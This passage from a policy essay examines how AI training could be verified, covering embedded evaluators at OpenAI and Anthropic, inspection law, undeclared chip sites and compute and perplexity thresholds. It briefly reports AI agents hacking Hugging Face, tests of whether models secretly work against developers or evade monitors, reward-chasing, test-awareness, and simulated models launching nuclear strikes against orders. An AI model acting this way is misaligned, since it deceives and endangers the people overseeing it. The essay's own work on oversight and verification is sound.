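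Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A single large network link at a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans network traffic at that speed, so the gap is less serious than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as a few engineers' salaries for several months. They were still calling for one in 2026, about a year after Harack and colleagues suggested that such hardware might take only months. Given the small cost, the lack of a demonstration is probably due more to a lack of interest from governments and companies than to a lack of technology.

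Companies could start on transcripts without waiting for new hardware. Shavit suggests that they keep and publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help one another check them. This would show which parts of the process work, though it would not prove that a company had declared all its training.

The same idea could help a host reassure a rival about one announced run. Each day, the host could give the visitors a hash of that day's checkpoints and data. The visitors couldn't check much at the time. But if the host kept the originals, a neutral data center, even one built after the run, could rerun parts of the training years later. The delay might make the host more willing to agree, because its secrets would be out of date by then. But the rival would not learn about a broken promise until long after the model was in use.

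## What have outside evaluators inside AI companies been allowed to see?

Since the summer of 2026, small teams of outside evaluators have studied AI training from inside OpenAI and Anthropic by reading internal records and questioning staff. This is the closest existing practice to observing a training run. Unlike inspectors from a rival state, the evaluators come from private organizations and were invited by the companies. They mostly want to know whether the models are safe, not whether another country has reason to be afraid.

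### From testing models to visiting companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release and needed the company's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included contract excerpts that required assessors to submit their publications for written approval. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

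Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a model could do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Apollo gives the example of the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

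METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, reported that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they acknowledged was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

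OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that while drafting and editing they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. Foreign observers who hoped for another invitation would feel the same pressure to be polite.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad, redacted summary. The researchers had no right to disclose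 the redacted material. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed, but they had not checked the fixes.

### The September pledges

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". On 18 September Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. Many details were still unsettled, including what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

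Later that month President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is only a page long and has no rules for how the reviews should work, so the companies had to negotiate the rules with the evaluators, who depended on the companies for access.

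### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to six people from METR. They have office space, company laptops and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

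On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out terms that are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

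| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams can see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, training data, training records and checkpoints relevant to agreed questions | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, plus selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
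| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Authorized employees chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can explain the tests |
| Publication | Findings that Anthropic can't veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't answer | One report, with no results about unreleased models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |

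Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test the claims that training did not reward such behavior, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can query unfinished versions of models and see the rewards they received in training and any available records of their reasoning. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not just because it would look bad.

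Apollo can't publish a claim based only on an employee's word. It must either establish the fact independently or get an attestation, OpenAI's formal confirmation that the claim is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

Transluce has promised to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This first public report won't include anything about the unreleased models, which are probably the ones a rival government would worry about most.

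### Watching a run from the inside

METR and Goodfire are doing the work at OpenAI that most resembles observing a training run. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will have samples of checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Within that material, it can choose what to search for and which experiments to run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment.

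Goodfire will have access to signals from inside the model during training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers look for patterns in them that go with a particular concept or behavior. If a pattern linked to deception grew stronger from one checkpoint to the next, engineers could investigate before the run ended, even if the model's answers still looked harmless.

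IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, calls Goodfire's safety work with OpenAI "model forensics". Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to look for known risks and unusual behavior during training, including problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. They will also help OpenAI find the causes of unwanted behavior and correct it.

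A rival could learn far more about a model from a team like Goodfire's than from a power meter. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the model. A foreign team that did the same work would be helping its rival, the host, build better AI, and would see the internal signals that the host would most want to keep secret.

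Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it might examine. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers. These ties don't make its technical work unreliable, but they make Goodfire look more like a contractor than an inspector.

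### Who controls the report?

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

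Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

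These replies contradict Reuters less than they seem to. One of its sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October, and the terms METR received a week later were much better than those Reuters described. Anthropic also confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some reports. Public criticism may have helped METR get better terms, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

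Evaluators can also lose their independence through money. On the day Anthropic chose Faculty, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is working at OpenAI unpaid, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

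### Is it employee-like access?

OpenAI's November agreements do not give evaluators the same access as an ordinary employee, as Transluce said when it announced its agreement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both positions appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

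The approved list matters more because in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

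These are serious complaints from people who know the company well but have a grievance against it. *Mother Jones* made similar criticisms, and its parent organization is suing OpenAI. The published terms are stronger evidence, because anyone can see that a six-week visit with approved interviews is not the access an employee gets.

Another dispute began in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and was limiting the assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance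 de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

Both accounts could be accurate. Records from the largest reinforcement learning run could help Apollo judge whether that run rewarded deception, but they would not show whether models had tried to deceive anyone during internal use. OpenAI had said from the start that the assessment would have two stages, so Apollo's access could still widen. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if Apollo explained which missing records had prevented a conclusion.

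*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, had recommended something much closer to permanent supervision. Assessments would be continuous, and evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. A short visit can show how a company operated during those weeks, but the company can change its models and monitoring as soon as the evaluators leave.

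### Access that a company can't refuse

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison helps explain the daily work but is misleading about power, because a bank examiner has legal authority and doesn't need the bank's invitation.

The European Commission has some of that authority over AI companies. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the company. If those are not enough to judge whether the company is following the law, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the source code.

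A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Russia faced no such penalty when it turned away Vienna Document inspectors in 2022.

The Commission can use these powers on an American company because the company wants to sell its models in Europe. The AI Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, and it exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. The Commission's powers are therefore weakest over the secret training runs that a foreign government would most want to inspect.

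China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to explain to official inspectors where their training data came from, how much there was, how people labeled it and how the algorithms work. Companies must give inspectors the technical help and data they need, and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. The rules cover only services for the public in China, so they don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public.

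The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place US government evaluators inside American AI companies. Their position would be stronger than METR's at Anthropic because the company could not end the arrangement at will. The bill would help the US government understand its own industry, but it would not give the Chinese government any right to see the results. Likewise, placing Chinese inspectors in Chinese companies would not give the US government a right to see what they found.

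Some companies have let an allied government test their models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center found two previously unknown security flaws in an OpenAI product. But even an allied government may not get to finish its checks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the British institute could not properly test the final version.

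### What two governments could borrow

The most useful practice for governments to copy would be the duty to say what the host has withheld. Suppose inspectors at a data center ask for 20 records and receive 17. Without a notice of what was withheld, their government might learn only that the visit went well. A notice could state that two of the missing records show how the chips are connected and that the third lists the hall's users. The government would probably accept the first two refusals, since managed access allows a host to protect such secrets. It could then concentrate on the third, because an unnamed user might be conducting an undeclared training run.

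Attestations could also help. An engineer who tells a visitor that a training run finished on Friday might be mistaken or have misunderstood the question. If the host government confirms the date in a signed statement, inspectors can compare it with power readings and later records, and a lie is harder to explain away as a misunderstanding. Inspectors should be able to report a refusal to sign, as in Apollo's agreement.

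In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators' job is to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Governments could use the same method. A host government could claim that a training run used no more than 10^26 operations and that no other run took place in the same hall. The host and the inspecting government could then agree on which records might prove each claim false. This would give inspectors a reason to see those records and the host a reason to refuse unrelated requests.

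Rules on conflicts of interest would need more changes. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which can reduce the risk that an evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor. Two governments could bar inspectors from working for an AI company for a few years after a visit. But an inspector from a rival state already works for the competitor, and no cool-off period could stop that government from questioning its inspectors when they got home.

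Employee-like access would be almost impossible to give to a rival state's observers. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but an engineer who spoke that freely to a rival state's officials could be prosecuted for espionage. A host official would probably have to sit in on interviews, and the engineers would say less.

Public criticism also puts less pressure on governments than on companies. METR can object publicly to a redaction, and Anthropic has reason to care because it wants customers and lawmakers to trust it. A government can dismiss the same objection as foreign propaganda. The OpenAI Foundation's committee might settle a dispute for Transluce, but two governments have no such body above them. They could set up a joint commission like the one the INF Treaty created for compliance disputes, but it could act only when both sides agreed.

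## What would observers still miss?

Even if a host let inspectors confirm everything it had written about its declared sites, a rival government would still not know whether the host had other sites or what it would do with the finished models. Wider access could greatly help inspectors determine whether other sites exist, but it could hardly help them predict a government's future decisions.

### Undeclared sites

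Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the control of AI chips into three jobs: watching the chips a verifier knows about, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. A verifier can watch known chips one by one and track new chips from the handful of factories that make them, even if the chips end up in small clusters. But smaller undeclared sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings. Even so, two of the eight international proposals they compared contain no measure for finding undeclared sites.

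They are more confident about the chips a verifier already knows about, because someone could cut power to the whole site as a last resort. Foreign observers would not be able to do this themselves.

Epoch AI has identified large sites that hold about 3 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15 percent. It cataloged only large sites, so the other 85 percent aren't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a very rough upper limit on the largest undeclared cluster, though many of those chips probably belong to small owners who have nothing to hide.

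Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a small building, while a 1-megawatt site can use cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure comes from an analysis in which image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it, but four is a tiny sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

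How much this matters depends on the size of training run the verifier wants to catch. The times below assume H100s working at 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second:

| Chips at an undeclared site | Power for the chips | Could satellites find it? | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very probably | 29 days | 3 days |
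| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Usually | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Often not | 8 years | 289 days |

A site too small for satellites to notice would need years to break a limit of 10^26 operations, but could break a limit of 10^25 in less than a year. The table assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

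The best way to address undeclared clusters is to monitor the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If inspectors could track every new chip from these factories to a declared site, they would have to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. An undeclared cluster that received no new chips would also gradually fall behind. But inspectors would need access to the factories in Taiwan and South Korea and to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, which observers at a data center would not have.

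Insiders could also help find undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests paying people who report them. The proposal is modelled on the American financial regulator's practice of giving informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. However, an engineer at a secret government project would risk far more than a career, and might be unwilling to help a foreign power for any sum.

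### Training at several sites at once

A limit on what each site may do depends on a training run staying in one place. Runs usually do, because the chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. Some newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer between exchanges. Groups that exchange corrections only every 100 steps send a hundredth as much data, so they no longer have to be in the same building.

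Suppose ten data centers each use 10,000 chips for 30 days for part of the same training run. Each performs about 10^25 operations, so together they perform about 10^26. If the host has to announce only sites that perform more than 10^26, it doesn't have to announce any of them. An inspector who visited one of the ten would correctly report that it was far below the limit.

Daley calls this an accounting problem, distinct from detecting a secret cluster. The verifier may be able to see all ten sites but not tell that they are working on the same model. Access to records could fix much of this. The parties could set the limit for each model instead of each site, and require every site to name the model it was working on and hand over hashes of its checkpoints. The verifier could then add up each model's operations across sites and, if it doubted the names, compare some of the checkpoints at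 a neutral data center.

This would be harder if the ten sites belonged to different companies in different countries. An agreement between the United States and China wouldn't give either country a right to records in a third country, and Daley accepts that a working system would need other states that host chips to cooperate.

Counting chips nationally would be a useful backstop. The IAEA's equation for nuclear material also works for hardware. If a country starts the year with 2 million chips, acquires 500,000 and scraps 100,000, it should have 2.4 million left. Even if inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 24,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, so the inspectors would have to find out whether those chips had broken, gone abroad or never left the warehouse.

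Even perfect accounts of the chips in the ledger would miss any chips outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the graphics cards in gaming computers, but warn that these could become more useful with training methods that need less communication between chips. Baker and colleagues say a verifier would have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as undeclared data centers. Nobody has shown how to do that for millions of consumer devices.

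### Better models from fewer operations

Even a verifier that knew every operation a host had performed might misjudge how capable the resulting model was. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were the most capable models available when they came out. A rule that required notice of runs above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

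The main reason is better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. California and New York both use that number in their laws on advanced AI.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation is more credible because much of the burden would fall on Anthropic.

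Lowering the threshold would cover important models that a high one misses. A domestic regulator can do this fairly easily, because companies have to answer its questions. A foreign verifier would again face the problem of undeclared sites, since 1,000 chips could carry out a run of 10^25 operations in under a year, and satellites may not find a site that small.

Any fixed compute threshold will also become outdated, perhaps faster than the threefold yearly fall in compute mentioned earlier suggests. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was measuring overall progress, not compute alone. But if compute savings also came twice as fast, a threshold would be about nine times too high after one year instead of two.

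Reinforcement learning and longer inference further weaken the link between large training runs and new abilities. With reinforcement learning, a company can greatly improve a model without starting again from a larger base. A finished model can also often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. Daley points out that the extra time can add new abilities without a new training run, so the host would have nothing to announce. Observers might see a busier data center and assume the company had more customers.

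Some readers thought Kaplan's disclosure undermined the whole idea of monitoring compute. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it really bad news for most proposed agreements. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with about a third as much, which is still 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but Nesov is right that a threshold can miss many good models and still catch the most dangerous one, at least for a while.

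Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. This suggests counting all the compute a developer uses in a year, not just its largest run. A company that trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations may have used many times that on experiments, which require buildings full of chips.

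Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can use the operation count to confirm that a run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit prevents the harm that worried governments.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, has proposed measuring the model itself. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a document it has not seen and records the probability *p* it gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. Over *N* pieces, the loss is:

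loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as unsure as someone calling a coin toss. Lower is better.

OpenAI tests its models on parts of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI's Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

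The measure has real advantages over counting operations. It reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and developers can take it before reinforcement learning begins. But Kaplan thinks it would make a poor limit on its own, and the strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's older models. 机器之心 compares their loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

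| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so the two companies disagree more about what to do than about the facts.

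Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its score look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its perplexity. A limit on the base model could also push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. Kaplan supports this with automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which those with larger base models misbehaved less. This evidence is thin, because all four came from one company and the best-behaved was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

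Observers would also struggle to compare companies. As thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out, scores depend on the text a company uses for the test and on how its software divides that text into pieces. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for its Fable 5.2 model and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this does not mean Fable is three times better. Two governments would need one shared test, using text that neither country's developers had trained on, and would have to agree on how much of it should be in Chinese.

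They would also need access to the model, because they couldn't work out its perplexity from power readings. The host could run the test inside a sealed facility and release only whether the model was above or below the agreed threshold. The exact score would reveal precisely how far the host had progressed, and that kind of information can make a close race more dangerous. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores helped its competitors, but a government may be less willing to help a military rival.

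Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add other evidence, including tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This list is sensible for embedded evaluators, who already see some of this material, but a foreign delegation would need nearly as much access as they have.

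### Finding out in time

Wasil and colleagues want verification to catch a breach before the offender gains any meaningful advantage. With missiles, a verifier may have months between the first suspicious shipment and a force large enough to matter. But an AI developer can finish a training run and copy the model before an inspector arrives.

Even the chemical weapons rules for challenge inspections would be too slow for a site like Colossus 2, because they let a host keep inspectors out for five days after the first notice. A 32-hour run that began when the notice arrived could end more than three days before inspectors got in. Daley writes that discovering a run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

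The advantage can also begin long before the public hears of a model. Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released. The strongest, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rival that tested only public models would have been at least one model behind.

Faster access could solve part of this. Daley recommends records that reach the verifier during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and penalties both sides agree on in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of trade privileges. Requiring advance notice also helps, because an unannounced run is then a breach as soon as it starts, and the verifier doesn't have to wait to see what the model can do.

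A compulsory delay after training could give verifiers more time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that developers wait some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research. A two-week delay agreed between governments would let experts check records and test the model while the host kept it idle. But only an honest host would comply, so the verifier would still have to detect cheating during training.

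### What the owner does next

Working faster would not help observers learn a model's purpose, because the owner of a general-purpose model may decide how to use it after they have left. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives examples of arms makers that have partnered with AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An observer who watched the training of a model later used in a weapon might have truthfully reported that it was a commercial product.

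Adapting a model also takes much less computing than training it. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. A thousand H100 chips could perform that many in about three days. Often the owner could connect the model to military data and give it different instructions without training it further.

Full access to a model would show observers its abilities and some of its habits, but not whether a government intends to put it in charge of anything. Observers could ask to see tests of how the model acts in an imaginary crisis, which would be useful. Help Net Security describes simulations in which researchers gave language models the role of national leaders. All five models in one study tended to escalate conflicts, and in a later study some of the twelve newer models disobeyed orders by launching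 nuclear strikes.

A more practical approach is for governments to make promises about conduct instead of purpose. A government could promise that a human will approve every nuclear launch, or that it won't connect a particular model to weapons. Inspectors would struggle to check either promise, for the same reason they can't rule out a change to a drone's software after an exercise. But if the promise is clear and specific, defectors and intelligence agencies could at least report that the government had broken it.

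### Three inspections or seven?

Since some doubt will always remain, governments have to decide how much to accept. They faced the same decision in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven.

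Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three at random would have a 14 percent chance of finding at least one test. With seven inspections, the chance would be 31 percent. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist could work out these percentages, but couldn't say whether a 31 percent chance was enough to protect the United States, or whether four more visits would expose too many Soviet secrets.

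The two sides also disagreed about procedures and never reached agreement. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors.

Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by Nancy Gallagher, who argues that how much doubt to accept is a political choice. Science narrows that choice by showing what instruments can detect and what cheating would involve. But in the debate over nuclear testing, opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would be easy and treated any remaining chance of it as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what a cheat would lose if caught. Both sides used real technical arguments, but neither could derive from them how much doubt to accept.

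An agreement on AI would raise the same questions about how large a run the verifier must be able to catch, how often, and how soon. Daley fears that opponents will present every conceivable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless, though some of the defects they point out may be real. Governments could make the argument more honest by testing the instruments together and agreeing on a standard before either side has a particular suspicion to defend or attack.

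### One false alarm a day

A demanding standard also means more accusations against innocent hosts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 of them and runs one test a day at each. Nobody has measured the error rate of such a system at real sites, but assume that it wrongly raises an alarm only once in every 1,000 tests:

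1,000 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 365 false alarms a year

Now suppose that two sites break the rules that year and that the test catches 90 percent of violations. The verifier can expect about 367 alarms, of which fewer than two are real. Only about one alarm in 200 is genuine, even though the test is right 99.9 percent of the time at an innocent site. A government that made a public accusation after every alarm would soon lose its credibility, and a guilty host could point to hundreds of mistakes in its defense.

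The verifier would do better to follow each alarm with a different kind of check, such as a comparison with the site's network records, than to make the test less sensitive and miss more violations. If this second check also catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms, it will confirm fewer than four false alarms and one or two real ones, so about a third of the confirmed alarms would be real. The two checks have to fail for different reasons, though, because an unusual but innocent job that triggered both would still be mistaken for a violation.

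That would leave about five cases a year for inspectors to visit. Seven inspections would cover them, but three would leave about two unresolved.

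## What have governments agreed to, and what is proposed next?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing they have published would let either country's officials visit the other's data centers, observe its military AI exercises or inspect anything else there. Researchers have proposed much more, up to a treaty that would halt the most advanced training.

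### The incident channel

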